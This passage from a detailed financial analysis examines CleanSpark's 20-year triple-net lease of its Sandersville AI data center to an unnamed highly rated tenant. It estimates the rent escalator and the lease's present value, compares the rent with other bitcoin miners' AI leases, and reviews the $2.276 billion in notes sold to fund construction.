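Schultz told Hickman that the tenant wanted to remain "somewhat anonymous" and had asked CleanSpark to disclose nothing beyond its general description. He also called the project a "high-performance compute AI data center with proprietary technology". That is more specific than the July announcement and suggests that the usual description of the contract as an AI lease is probably accurate.

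This kind of secrecy is common enough that it isn't a warning sign by itself. In February, Milbank (2026), another law firm, described a $3.8 billion bond sale for a data center in Storey County, Nevada, with 200 MW of critical IT capacity and a triple-net lease. The firm identified the tenant only as an "investment grade-rated hyperscale tenant".

An outsider can't look up the credit rating of an unnamed company. Lenders and their lawyers can usually learn the name under a confidentiality agreement, while ordinary shareholders have to rely on CleanSpark's description. CleanSpark may not name the tenant even after the rent becomes a large part of its revenue. US accounting rules require a company to disclose that one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not who the customer is.

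### What "high investment grade" means

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. The three largest agencies are S&P, Moody's and Fitch, and their scales match up as follows:

| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Group |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Investment grade |
| AA+ to AA− | Aa1 to Aa3 | Investment grade |
| A+ to A− | A1 to A3 | Investment grade |
| BBB+ to BBB− | Baa1 to Baa3 | Investment grade |
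| BB+ and lower | Ba1 and lower | Below investment grade |

None of these scales has a step called "high investment grade", so CleanSpark can use the phrase without committing itself to a particular rating. A natural reading is A− or better, because calling anything in the lowest investment-grade row high would be odd. Schultz said the tenant's rating was "amongst the highest in the cohort", which might point to AA− or above if he was comparing it with the largest cloud companies. If he meant the tenants of other bitcoin miners, the comparison would be less informative, since some of those tenants have no investment-grade rating.

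A tenant with a good credit rating today could also have a weaker one by the 2040s. General Electric had S&P's top rating until 2009 and had fallen to BBB+ less than ten years later. It kept paying its debts, so a downgrade doesn't mean that a tenant will stop paying rent. But a downgrade would make the remaining years of the lease less certain and could lower the price a buyer would pay for the property.

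### Who signed the lease, and why there is no credit backstop

The rating helps CleanSpark only if the company that has it is legally bound to pay. Large companies often sign leases through subsidiaries, and a parent company does not automatically owe its subsidiary's rent. There are several ways the Sandersville lease could be set up:

- The rated company signed the lease itself and owes the rent directly.
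- A subsidiary signed, and the rated parent guaranteed the rent. For CleanSpark this would be nearly as good, provided that the guarantee covers the whole amount and the whole term.
- A subsidiary signed without a guarantee. CleanSpark could then collect only what the subsidiary owns.

CleanSpark says it made the lease "directly with" the technology company, and Davis Polk uses the same words. This suggests that the rated company signed the lease, or at least that a parent company guaranteed it, because describing a lease with an unsupported subsidiary this way would be misleading, and the lenders would probably have noticed. Neither firm names the legal entity that signed as tenant. If the landlord is a CleanSpark affiliate, as Davis Polk's account suggests, CleanSpark can keep the project's debts separate from the rest of its business.

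CleanSpark also needed no credit backstop because it leases directly to the tenant, and a tenant with a strong credit rating of its own has little need for one. Some data center landlords rent to young companies that lenders don't trust to pay for decades. A stronger company then promises to cover the rent if the tenant fails, and may receive shares in the landlord in return. Schultz said that CleanSpark had no "credit wrappers", his term for such support, and had given away no equity for a backstop.

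The promise could weaken if the tenant has the right to transfer the lease freely. Clifford Chance warns that such a right "undermines the entire underwriting", because a highly rated tenant could pass the lease to a much weaker company. It recommends requiring the landlord's consent, with an objective test of the new tenant's credit rating or wealth, and keeping the original guarantor bound unless the new tenant passes. CleanSpark has not disclosed the lease's transfer rules.

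### The risk of relying on one tenant

All of the Sandersville rent comes from one company. If that company left, CleanSpark would lose all of the rent and have to find a new tenant for 175 MW. It might also have to rebuild parts of the site first, because the site was designed for the old tenant.

The $6.6 billion in contracted revenue would give CleanSpark only limited protection if the tenant went bankrupt. US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt tenant abandon a lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent. With 20 years left, the limit is roughly three years' rent, plus any overdue rent. At the average rent, three years would come to about $990 million, and CleanSpark would have to share the tenant's remaining assets with other creditors. With ten years left, the limit would be about a year and a half of rent.

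A tenant with a high credit rating is unlikely to go bankrupt, at least in the first years. It is more likely to stay solvent but no longer want the site. It would still owe the rent unless the lease lets it leave. It could also ask for better terms, and CleanSpark might find it hard to refuse if it hopes to win more business from the tenant.

The tenant will have reasons to stay, because it will have installed expensive computers and because large sites with power are hard to replace quickly. The first reason weakens as the computers age, and the tenant will have to decide several times in 20 years whether to install new ones there.

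### The Texas letter of intent

The lease and the letter of intent for up to 885 MW in Texas came out of the same search for tenants. CleanSpark had invited several large companies to study documents about its sites in a shared online archive. Schultz said all of them wanted everything on offer. The future Sandersville tenant took Sandersville first because that site could open soonest, and pressed for exclusivity on the rest.

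A letter of intent records the main terms that two parties hope to agree on. It usually does not require either party to complete the deal, although some parts, such as confidentiality, may be binding. Under a lease, the tenant has the right to use the property and must pay rent. The Texas letter of intent did not add to CleanSpark's contracted revenue.

The exclusivity agreement mainly restricted CleanSpark, since the tenant could still decide not to rent the sites. But CleanSpark also stood to benefit, because the two sides would not have had to negotiate every term again. Schultz said the Texas agreement referred back to many of the Sandersville terms.

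CleanSpark did not always clearly distinguish the Sandersville lease from the 885 MW in Texas, which was still under exclusive negotiation. Its July announcement put the 885 MW in the subheading and called Sandersville "the first chapter of a substantially larger relationship". In August, Schultz counted the Texas capacity as "885 megawatts of commercial growth", but said on the same call that the company was "in an exclusivity window, not at the finish line".

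Regulatory conditions in Texas worsened within weeks. Henry Hearle, an analyst at B. Riley Securities, said Austin County had adopted a moratorium on AI data centers on July 27 and asked whether it would affect Sealy. Schultz replied that the moratorium was temporary and that courts had overturned many similar local restrictions. The governor's audit followed in early August. ERCOT had also not yet decided whether the second 300 MW at Brazoria, about a third of the Texas capacity, needed further study.

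Schultz said in August that talks with the tenant had not slowed. If the tenant dropped out, he expected another company to come forward quickly, perhaps on better terms, because rents were rising. But by late November the exclusivity period had expired without a lease. CFi.CN reported that work on the power facilities at both Texas sites was on schedule, with the first power due in mid-2027.

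## Working out the yearly rent and the value of the extensions

The two published lease totals each add up decades of rent, while CleanSpark's costs and loan payments fall in particular years. The totals are enough to estimate each year's rent and, from that, what the lease is worth today.

The rent averages $330 million a year over the first 20 years, or about $1.89 million per megawatt of critical IT load. The two extensions add $5.0 billion over ten years, or $500 million a year, which is about $2.86 million per megawatt.

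The option years therefore look about 50% more expensive than the first 20, mainly because they come last. The rent rises every year, so the average over years 21 to 30 has to be higher than the average over years 1 to 20, even if nothing else changes when the first extension begins.

### Deriving the escalator

The two totals allow a rough estimate of the yearly rent increase. CleanSpark (2026) again gave no percentage for it in its August operational update. The average rent is 52% higher in the option years than in the first 20 years, and the midpoints of the two periods are 15 years apart, so the rent rises by about 2.8% a year.

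The exact method uses the formula for a sum that grows at a steady rate. If R is the first year's rent, g the yearly rise and n the number of years, then:

total rent = R × ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g

Dividing the 30-year total by the 20-year total removes R:

11.6 / 6.6 = ((1 + g)^30 − 1) / ((1 + g)^20 − 1)

The left side is about 1.758. The equation can't be simply rearranged to solve for g, but we can find g by trying a few values. The table keeps the 20-year total at exactly $6.6 billion.

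| Escalator | First-year rent | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | $272 million | $11.0 billion |
| 2.5% | $258 million | $11.3 billion |
| 2.9% | $248 million | $11.6 billion |
| 3.0% | $246 million | $11.7 billion |
| 3.5% | $233 million | $12.0 billion |

An escalator of 2.9% fits best, but 3% also works because "$6.6 billion" could be any amount from $6.55 billion to $6.65 billion. For example, a true total of $6.56 billion would grow to $11.6 billion at 3%. Because both totals are rounded, the escalator could be anywhere from about 2.7% to 3.1%. Landlords and tenants usually agree on round percentages, so 3% is the most likely in that range.

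### The rent in each year

At 3%, the rent would develop like this:

| Lease year | Rent for the year | Per MW of critical IT load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $246 million | $1.40 million |
| 5 | $276 million | $1.58 million |
| 10 | $320 million | $1.83 million |
| 11 | $330 million | $1.89 million |
| 20 | $431 million | $2.46 million |
| 21 (first option year) | $444 million | $2.54 million |
| 30 (last option year) | $579 million | $3.31 million |

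CleanSpark's yearly rent would not reach the advertised average of $330 million until the eleventh year. The first ten years would bring in about $2.8 billion and the second ten about $3.8 billion. Comparing the average with the interest due in the first years therefore overstates how easily CleanSpark can pay that interest.

CleanSpark's income statement may not show this difference, because under US accounting rules a landlord with an ordinary operating lease generally spreads the fixed rent evenly over the term. CleanSpark could then report about $330 million of revenue in the first full year while receiving $246 million in cash, and the gap would appear in the cash flow statement.

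### How firm the estimate is

These yearly figures are inferred from two rounded totals. They assume that the rent rises at the same rate every year for 30 years and that the tenant pays for all 175 MW from the first day. Either assumption could be wrong.

The rent might jump when the first extension begins. A first-year rent of $272 million, a 2% escalator throughout and an extra 13% increase at the start of year 21 would also produce totals of $6.6 billion and $11.6 billion. Some leases instead reset the rent to the market level at each extension. The $11.6 billion would then depend on CleanSpark's guess about rents in the late 2040s. A steady escalator is the simpler explanation, and the result being so close to a round number supports it.

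The assumption of full delivery on the first day is almost certainly wrong, since the late-2027 date applies only to the first hall. If, for illustration, there were four equal halls and CleanSpark handed one over every six months, a first-year rate of $246 million for the whole campus would bring CleanSpark only about $92 million in the first twelve months.

The effect on the escalator depends on when the tenant's 20 years start:

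- If each hall has its own 20-year term, every hall follows the same pattern at a different time. The estimate of 2.9% stands.
- If all the halls share one term that starts with the first handover, the $6.6 billion includes some thin early years. The estimate falls to about 2.7%. An escalator of 2.5% would then just fit the rounded totals, and 3% would no longer fit.

So the range of 2.7% to 3.1% is narrower than the real uncertainty. It covers rounding only.

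Even without the text of the lease, CleanSpark's later filings should allow a better check. Once an operating lease has started, a landlord must publish a table of the payments it expects in each of the next five years, with a total for the years after that. The percentage increase from one year's payment to the next is the escalator, as long as both years come after the last hall has opened and the table includes no other leases.

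### What the rent is worth today

A payment due in 2047 is worth less than the same amount paid in 2027, because the earlier payment can earn a return in the meantime. Discounting accounts for this by dividing each payment by (1 + d) once for each year until it is due. Here d is the discount rate, the yearly return an investor could expect from an investment of similar risk.

At a discount rate of 8%, the first year's rent of $246 million, paid at the end of the year, is worth $227 million at the start of the lease. The $431 million due in year 20 is worth $92 million. Although the rent rises by 3% a year, the present value of each year's payment is almost 5% lower than that of the year before.

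A formula adds up all the years at once:

present value = R × (1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + d))^n) / (d − g)

For the first 20 years, with g at 3% and d at 8%:

1. 1.03 divided by 1.08 is 0.9537.
2. That number to the 20th power is 0.3875.
3. 1 minus 0.3875 is 0.6125, and dividing by 0.05 gives 12.25.
4. 12.25 times $246 million is about $3.0 billion.

The same steps with n = 30 give about $3.7 billion, so the extensions add about $0.7 billion if the tenant uses both. On average, a dollar of rent is worth about 46 cents if it comes from the first 20 years and about 14 cents if it comes from the extensions.

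The choice of 8% is an assumption. A company with a very strong credit rating can borrow for less, which is an argument for a lower rate once the tenant is paying. Before the handover there is also the risk that CleanSpark builds late or not at all, which calls for a higher one. The result changes considerably:

| Discount rate | First 20 years | Option years, if used |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
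| 8% | $3.0 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 10% | $2.6 billion | $0.5 billion |

The exact escalator matters much less for the present value. With a 2% escalator and the same $6.6 billion total, the first 20 years would be worth $3.1 billion at an 8% discount rate. Even a flat rent of $330 million a year would raise that only to about $3.2 billion. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident in the present value at a given discount rate without knowing the rent for any particular year.

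Timing has a larger effect, as all these values apply to the start of the lease. At the beginning of December 2026, about a year before the first planned handover, the $3.0 billion was worth about $2.8 billion. If CleanSpark hands over four halls at six-month intervals, each with its own 20-year term, it was worth about $2.6 billion. Monthly rent payments, instead of payments at the end of each year, would add roughly 4% to the value.

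These values don't deduct the construction cost of $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion. They also leave out the land and building, which CleanSpark will still own when the lease ends. Each $1 billion that the property is worth after 20 years adds about $215 million to the value at the start of the lease. That amount can't simply be added to the value of the option years, because CleanSpark gets the property back ten years later if the tenant extends twice.

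### How inflation changes the result

If the escalator is a fixed percentage, the rent rises by that percentage whatever happens to prices. CleanSpark gains purchasing power when inflation is below 3% and loses it when inflation is above. In prices at the start of the lease, the $6.6 billion would be worth:

- about $5.3 billion with inflation of 2% a year;
- about $4.8 billion with inflation of 3%;
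- about $4.3 billion with inflation of 4%.

With 4% inflation, the buying power of the rent in year 20 would equal that of $197 million at the start of the lease, less than the first year's rent. With 2% inflation, it would equal that of $290 million.

Under the triple-net lease, CleanSpark loses only on the rent itself, because the tenant bears any rise in running costs.

Investors already include expected inflation in the 8% return they ask for, so subtracting these amounts from the $3.0 billion would count inflation twice. Inflation reduces the value of the lease only if it turns out higher than investors expected.

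### Who gains from the extension options

The tenant alone decides whether to extend the lease. A tenant that considers only rent will extend only if the lease rent is below the market rate. If rent in the option years follows the escalator, it will be about $444 million in year 21.

Suppose the market rent for the campus starts at the same $246 million as the lease. If market rents rise by 4% a year, the campus could bring in about $538 million in year 21. The tenant would extend and save almost $95 million that year alone. If market rents rise by only 2% a year, the campus would bring in about $365 million. The tenant could then look for a cheaper site, or ask CleanSpark for a lower rent and point out that it is free to leave.

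In the 4% case, the tenant's savings over the ten option years would be worth about $190 million at the start of the lease, discounted at 8%. If the two cases were equally likely, the options would be worth half that to the tenant, or about $95 million. This is about 3% of the value of the first 20 years, so CleanSpark gave up little by granting the options. It may also have received something in return, such as a higher starting rent.

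Schultz said in August that rents were rising, which implies that the options favor the tenant. If rents keep rising faster than the escalator, the tenant will be able to pay less than the market rent for up to 30 years. But a shortage of connected power in 2026 is weak evidence about rents in 2047.

High inflation would make this worse for CleanSpark. Market rents would probably rise faster than the fixed escalator, which would give the tenant a good reason to extend at a below-market rent.

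Total rent reaches $11.6 billion only if the tenant extends the lease twice. The first extension adds about $2.3 billion and the second about $2.7 billion. The tenant can leave after the first extension, which lasts five years. It would make both decisions late in its time on the site, the second around 2052.

The $11.6 billion is therefore the rent CleanSpark would receive if the tenant used every right it has, not contracted revenue or a forecast. CleanSpark calls the $6.6 billion "contracted revenue", but its July announcement also lists both totals as "expected contract value", which makes them look more alike than they are. The risk statement in the same announcement mentions "uncertainty as to whether the lease extension options will be exercised". In November, CFi.CN reported only the $6.6 billion, which is the better figure to use.

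### What a 20-year-old data center would be worth

The comparison with market rents should also account for the building's age. If construction costs rise by 3% a year, as the rent does, a new data center of the same size would cost $3.2 billion to $3.8 billion by year 21. The tenant would then be paying the rent of a new building for a 20-year-old one, and would want a good reason to do so.

The tenant might have reason to extend the lease. The land and the 248 MW grid connection don't wear out the way chillers and batteries do, and if connected power is still scarce in the 2040s, they could be worth more than the building. Staying would also save the tenant from having to move its computers and network to another site while keeping its services running. And since the tenant has to replace worn-out equipment during the lease, parts of the data center could be fairly new when it ends.

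The tenant partly controls how new the equipment is. If the tenant plans to leave after year 20, it has little reason to buy new chillers in year 18. Leases normally set the condition in which a tenant must return the property, and CleanSpark would need a strict clause to avoid getting back a campus with worn-out equipment. Even well-maintained equipment may be out of date. Halls designed for the computers of 2027 may have the wrong cooling for those of 2047, or floors that can't carry their weight.

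CleanSpark might well prefer offering a discount to leaving the campus empty. A 20% discount for the first five option years would cost about $470 million, slightly more than a year's rent at the contract rate. If CleanSpark expected the campus to stand empty for much longer than a year, it would be better off accepting the lower rent, even before counting the cost of a refit.

The tenant could therefore stay for 30 years and still pay less than $11.6 billion. CleanSpark is unlikely to receive more than the contract rent in the option years, because the tenant can extend if market rents are higher. The exception would be if the tenant left for its own reasons while rents were high, since CleanSpark could then rent the campus to someone else at the higher price.

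## Comparing the rent with other miners' leases

CleanSpark's rent at Sandersville averages about $1.89 million a year per megawatt of critical IT load. On the August earnings call, Schultz said the economics were "among the best in the space" on a risk-adjusted basis, according to StatementDog's transcript. He added that headline comparisons can mislead because leases differ in length, structure, risk and financing. He is right, and an outsider can test his claim about the economics by adjusting for those differences.

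### How to compare two leases

1. Use the same megawatts. Dividing the rent by gross capacity makes it look about 30% lower than dividing it by critical IT load. At Sandersville and most of the sites below, critical load is about 70% of gross capacity, so anyone who has only a gross figure can multiply it by 0.7.
2. Use the same years. With the same starting rent and escalator, a 20-year lease has a higher average than a 10-year one.
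3. Subtract any running costs that the landlord pays, to get from rent to NOI.
4. Check who owes the rent, and whether a stronger company guarantees it.

### Cipher's lease and the choice of megawatts

In November 2025, the bitcoin miner Cipher Mining announced a 10-year, $830 million lease with Fluidstack, which provides cloud computing for AI. The announcement's title gives the gross capacity, 56 MW, but the critical IT load is 39 MW.

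| Average rent per MW a year | Cipher | Sandersville |
|---|---|---|
| Gross capacity | $1.48 million | $1.33 million |
| Critical IT load | $2.13 million | $1.89 million |

Cipher earns 11% more than CleanSpark per gross megawatt and 13% more per critical megawatt. Dividing Cipher's rent by the 56 MW in the title and comparing the result with Sandersville's $1.89 million would make Cipher appear to earn 21% less.

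Cipher already had a larger lease with Fluidstack, for 168 MW of critical load and about $3 billion over ten years, according to Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*. That is $1.79 million per megawatt a year, so the November lease pays 19% more per megawatt. This supports Schultz's remark that rents were rising, although small additions to a site may also cost more per megawatt.

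Google agreed to guarantee $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations under the larger lease, or about 47% of the rent. The guarantee helps Cipher borrow for construction, but Cipher depends on Fluidstack for the rest of the rent. Google also received rights to buy about 5% of Cipher's shares, a cost that rent per megawatt doesn't include.

### Four other leases

- Riot Platforms at Rockdale, Texas. Riot Platforms (2026) announced a 20-year lease in August for about $9.1 billion, or $16.1 billion with two five-year extensions. Its release confirms that the 191 MW is critical IT load. Riot calls the tenant a "leading frontier AI lab". Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as reported in The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026).
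- TeraWulf at Hawesville, Kentucky. TeraWulf (2026) named Anthropic as its tenant in July. The lease covers 401 MW of critical load and about $19 billion over 20 years.
- Hut 8 at Beacon Point, Texas. In July, Hut 8 (2026) signed a 15-year, $9.8 billion triple-net lease for 352 MW of IT capacity, supplied by 500 MW from the utility. The tenant is an unnamed "high-investment-grade company" that had leased the same amount of space there in May.
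- Hut 8 at River Bend, Louisiana. Hut 8 (2025) leased 245 MW of IT capacity to Fluidstack in December 2025 for $7.0 billion over 15 years. This lease is also triple-net, and Google guarantees the payments for the whole 15 years.

### The rent over the same ten years

The table below estimates each lease's average annual rent over the first ten years, because Cipher's lease lasts only that long. The estimates depend on how much the rent rises each year. Hut 8 states an annual increase of 3.0% for both of its leases. Riot's 20-year and 30-year totals imply about 3%, using the same calculation that gave roughly 3% for Sandersville. TeraWulf's release doesn't include a rate, so the table assumes 3%.

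All amounts are per megawatt of critical IT load a year:

| Lease | Average over the full term | Average over the first ten years | NOI over the first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanSpark, Sandersville | $1.89 million | $1.61 million | about $1.6 million |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point | $1.86 million | $1.72 million | about $1.7 million |
| Hut 8, River Bend | $1.90 million | $1.76 million | about $1.7 million |
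| Riot, Rockdale | $2.38 million | $2.03 million | $1.63 million to $1.83 million |
| TeraWulf, Hawesville | $2.37 million | $2.02 million | not stated |
| Cipher, November 2025 | $2.13 million | $2.13 million | $1.70 million to $1.81 million (assumed margin) |

Rent at Sandersville is about 6% lower than at Beacon Point over the same ten years. It appears slightly higher when each lease is averaged over its full term, but only because CleanSpark's average includes years 16 to 20, when the rent will be at its highest.

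With all extensions, the leases at Sandersville, Rockdale and both Hut 8 sites could each run for 30 years, so their totals can be compared without assuming anything about the escalator. CleanSpark's rent would again be the lowest, averaging $2.21 million per megawatt a year. Hut 8 would average $2.38 million at Beacon Point and $2.41 million at River Bend, and Riot would average $2.81 million at Rockdale.

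### How much the cost split explains

Schultz argued that the higher margin on a triple-net lease makes the headline rent much less relevant. Riot's lease supports this. Its full title is "Data Center Lease and Services Agreement", which suggests that Riot will do more than collect rent. Riot expects to keep $7.3 billion to $8.2 billion of the $9.1 billion as NOI, a margin of 80% to 90%.

Riot's average rent is 26% higher than CleanSpark's, but its average net operating income is only 1% to 14% higher, so most of the extra rent goes to costs that Riot pays and CleanSpark doesn't.

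The cost split might explain less of Cipher's higher rent per megawatt. Davis Polk describes Cipher's larger contract as a colocation agreement, a type in which the landlord usually helps run the site. Schultz gave a margin of 80% to 85% for a modified gross lease. If Cipher keeps that share of the rent from its November lease, it still earns 6% to 12% more per megawatt than CleanSpark in the first ten years. TeraWulf would have to spend about 20% of its rent on running costs to fall to CleanSpark's level.

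The cost split doesn't explain any of the difference from Hut 8, which expects to keep all of the rent at Beacon Point and about 97% to 99% at River Bend.

### What a stronger tenant is worth

Neither Riot nor TeraWulf announced a completed guarantee with its lease. Riot said it was still finalizing an investment-grade credit backstop and was paying for early construction with a $573 million interim loan facility from Morgan Stanley. TeraWulf said only that it expected an investment-grade company to support its lease. CleanSpark says its tenant is highly rated and owes the rent directly.

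One way to value that advantage is to discount the riskier rent at a higher rate. Discounted at 8%, CleanSpark's expected NOI over 20 years is worth about $17.2 million per megawatt at the start of the lease. The midpoint of Riot's estimate is worth the same at a rate of 8.9%, and the top of Riot's range is worth the same at 9.6%.

So Sandersville is the better lease if Riot's tenant is risky enough to justify an extra return of about one to one and a half percentage points a year. That much extra is plausible for a young AI company without a guarantor, since bonds rated below investment grade often yield at least a percentage point more than highly rated ones. It is harder to justify once a strong company guarantees all the rent, but Riot may have to pay for that guarantee and has not said how much.

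The calculation also assumes that both landlords deliver the capacity they have leased. By the end of June, Riot had handed over 25 MW at Rockdale to the chipmaker AMD, on time and on budget by its own account, while CleanSpark had not yet delivered a data hall to anyone. A full adjustment for risk would count CleanSpark's lack of a track record against Sandersville, even though its tenant may be more creditworthy.

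### Beacon Point is the closest match

Hut 8's July lease is the best test of management's claim because it shares most of the features that CleanSpark emphasizes. It is triple-net, and Hut 8 describes the tenant as high investment grade. Hut 8 announced it six days after CleanSpark announced Sandersville. On the August call, Vecchiarelli said that CleanSpark's lease length, structure and tenant put it in "a rarified air amongst our peers". By then, Hut 8 had signed two such leases at Beacon Point, each for twice as much computing power as Sandersville.

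CleanSpark's remaining advantage is its longer lease. Its tenant has committed to 20 years of rent, while Hut 8's tenant has committed to 15, with the option of up to three five-year extensions.

The extra years make Sandersville's lease worth more per megawatt. At a discount rate of 8%, 20 years of rent at Sandersville is worth $17.2 million per megawatt, compared with $15.2 million for 15 years at Beacon Point. But Hut 8 could still earn rent at Beacon Point after year 15, from the same tenant or a new one. It would make up the difference if it collected about two-thirds of Sandersville's rent per megawatt in years 16 to 20.

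CleanSpark has in effect accepted about 6% less rent in exchange for protection against a bad market in the 2040s, a reasonable trade for a company that needs to borrow most of its construction costs. The trade will look worse if rents keep rising, because Hut 8 could replace a departing tenant at market rent five years sooner.

A longer lease is also less of an advantage against the AI labs' landlords. Riot and TeraWulf both have 20-year leases.

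### Hut 8's December lease

The strongest evidence against CleanSpark's claim is a lease Hut 8 announced on December 1, 2026, four months after Schultz made the claim. The 18-year, $7.2 billion lease is with an unnamed developer of advanced AI models, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out*. Hut 8 expects net operating income of $400 million a year from about 200 MW of utility capacity.

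Hut 8 will earn $2.0 million a year per gross megawatt, about 50% more than the $1.33 million at Sandersville. If critical load is 70% of gross capacity, that is almost $2.9 million a year per critical megawatt.

Hut 8's tenant may be less creditworthy than CleanSpark's, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Assuming a 3% escalator and the same 70% share, investors would have to discount Hut 8's rent at almost 14% for it to be worth the same per megawatt as CleanSpark's rent discounted at 8%.

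Hut 8's faster schedule may explain part of the premium. Its project already has power connected and is due to finish in the second quarter of 2027, at least a quarter before CleanSpark's first hall. Rents may also have risen since July. If so, CleanSpark's lower rent compared with the December lease would reflect signing early rather than negotiating badly.

### Whether Sandersville is among the best

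No single comparison can disprove a claim as vague as "among the best." At least one miner has signed a cheaper lease per megawatt than Sandersville's. Ionic Digital leased a 234 MW site in Texas to Nscale, an AI cloud company, for about $2 billion over ten years, according to Davis Polk's *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale*. That is about $0.85 million per megawatt a year, or $1.22 million if the 234 MW is gross capacity. Ionic's lease is also triple-net, so how costs are split doesn't explain the low rent.

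CleanSpark's claim is defensible against Riot's lease if the tenant's credit is worth a percentage point or more. It is weaker against Hut 8's Beacon Point lease, which has a higher rent, a similar cost split and a tenant that Hut 8 describes in the same terms CleanSpark uses for its own. Hut 8 also earns more per megawatt at River Bend than CleanSpark does in the same years. The River Bend tenant, Fluidstack, is weaker than the one CleanSpark says it has, but Google, rated AA+ by S&P, guarantees the rent for the full term.

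The evidence suggests that Sandersville's rent is below average for this group, but its lease is less risky than some of the others, and a strong tenant has committed to an unusually long term.

### What secret terms prevent an outsider from comparing

Construction cost is the most important missing figure. CleanSpark has published an estimate, but Hut 8's Beacon Point release doesn't include one. If Hut 8 spends $1 million more per megawatt than CleanSpark and needs a 10% annual return on that money, it would have to charge $100,000 more rent per megawatt a year, which is about the whole difference between the two leases. Ionic's rent might also be low because it doesn't have much to build.

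The megawatts may not be equivalent across leases either. Hut 8 redesigned its first hall at Beacon Point and fitted 57% more IT capacity onto the same land and utility supply. This can raise a landlord's income from a site even if the rent per critical megawatt stays the same, so it is useful to calculate the rent per gross megawatt as well.

Several other terms could change the ranking:

- The work included in the rent. CleanSpark's $6.6 billion may or may not include payment for the tenant's fit-out. In the second quarter, Riot earned $18.3 million from fit-out services for AMD and reported this separately from its $4.9 million of rent.
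- The price of a guarantee. Neither Riot's nor TeraWulf's announcement gives the cost of its guarantee, an expense that CleanSpark avoided.
- Penalties and exits. None of the announcements gives enough detail to put a price on these terms.
- Partial years. Riot's lease runs until June 2048, 20 years after it expects to deliver the full 191 MW, but the first 96 MW should open six months earlier. If the $9.1 billion includes rent for those months, the estimate for Riot is about 1% too high. CleanSpark hasn't published an end date, so the same correction isn't possible for Sandersville.

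The tenants' credit is also hard to compare while their names are secret. CleanSpark and Hut 8 each describe their tenant as "high investment grade", but the two tenants could be several rating steps apart, or even the same company.

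## Borrowing the money to build

CleanSpark will receive its first rent from Sandersville in late 2027 at the earliest and has to pay for most of the construction before then. In September 2026, one of its subsidiaries borrowed $2.276 billion for the project. Once the whole campus is open, the rent should comfortably cover the interest, but it won't come close to repaying the loan by 2031, when the full amount falls due. CleanSpark will almost certainly have to borrow again.

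### What the data center earns on its cost

CleanSpark has budgeted $10 million to $12 million per megawatt for construction, or $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion in total. Developers often judge a project by its return on cost, which is one year's net operating income (here, nearly all of the rent) divided by the construction cost.

| Yearly income | Return if the cost is $1.75 billion | Return if the cost is $2.1 billion |
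|---|---|---|
| 20-year average, $330 million | 18.9% | 15.7% |
| First full year, about $246 million (estimated) | 14.1% | 11.7% |

The lower row is the better one to compare with the cost of borrowing, because CleanSpark has to pay interest from the start.

Both rows probably overstate the project's return. Vecchiarelli, the finance chief, described the $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion as cash needed for capital expenditure, which normally excludes interest and bank fees. If those bring the full cost to about $2.5 billion, as estimated below, the return is about 13% using the average rent and 10% using the first full year's rent.

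### The notes CleanSpark sold in September

CleanSpark's subsidiary priced the notes on September 18, a day after proposing the sale. The main terms are:

| Term | September 2026 notes |
|---|---|
| Amount | $2.276 billion |
| Coupon (yearly interest on the full amount) | 7.875% |
| Price | 98.5 cents per dollar |
| Yield (yearly return to a buyer who holds to the end) | 8.25% |
| Due | 2031 |
| Issuer | a wholly owned subsidiary of CleanSpark |

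The coupon comes from NewsBTC's *CleanSpark Prices $2.276B Secured Notes For Sandersville Data Center* (2026), which summarizes CleanSpark's SEC filing. The price and yield come from 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026), a short news item on a Chinese financial site. The two accounts are consistent, since a five-year note with a 7.875% coupon yields almost exactly 8.25% at a price of 98.5. The Chinese headline reports a premium, but 98.5 is a discount.

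Because of the discount, CleanSpark received about $2.24 billion before fees and will have to repay $2.276 billion.

Both the Chinese item and The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* name the tenant as Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. CleanSpark has not confirmed this. Meta would fit the description "high investment grade", since S&P rated it AA− in late 2025. The two reports cover the same bond sale and may share a source, but the buyers of the notes had good reason to find out who would pay the rent.

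The notes are a high-yield bond, also called a junk bond, which normally means a rating of BB+ or lower. Their credit is not strong, even though the rent that is supposed to pay the interest comes from a tenant with strong credit.

The Form 8-K that CleanSpark filed with the SEC in September is the place to check the terms that matter most if something goes wrong:

- which assets the subsidiary pledged (in project bonds, usually the land, the building, the lease and the project's bank accounts);
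- whether CleanSpark itself guarantees the notes, or at least guarantees to finish the building;
- whether the subsidiary has to repay part of the debt before 2031;
- how much of the money it must hold in reserve for interest.

The guarantee matters most to CleanSpark's shareholders. Without a guarantee from the parent company, noteholders could normally take the campus after a default, but not the parent's bitcoin. If CleanSpark guaranteed completion of the building, it would have to pay for cost overruns even if it preferred to abandon the project.

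### Why the loan is larger than the construction budget

The notes exceed the high end of CleanSpark's budget by $176 million and the low end by $526 million. Financing costs can explain most of the difference. A developer with no rent coming in usually borrows enough to cover interest during construction as well as the construction itself.

The estimate below assumes that interest runs from the start of October 2026 and that CleanSpark hands over four equal halls, one every six months, starting at the end of 2027. It also assumes a fee of 1.5%.

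| Use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Construction | $1,750 million to $2,100 million |
| Interest for the 15 months before the first handover | $224 million |
| Interest that rent doesn't cover in the following year | $87 million |
| Discount on the notes | $34 million |
| Fees | $34 million |
| Total | $2,129 million to $2,479 million |

The notes would cover 107% of the total cost at the low end, which lenders rarely agree to, and 92% at the high end. Vecchiarelli gave a loan-to-cost target of more than 90% on the August earnings call, according to StatementDog's transcript. The size of the loan therefore suggests CleanSpark expects to spend close to $12 million per megawatt.

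There are other possible explanations. The lenders may have asked for a larger reserve, and covering six more months of interest would add $90 million. The loan might also pay for some of the fit-out work that CleanSpark agreed to do for the tenant. However, CleanSpark earns some interest on money it has borrowed but not yet spent, which reduces the amount it needs.

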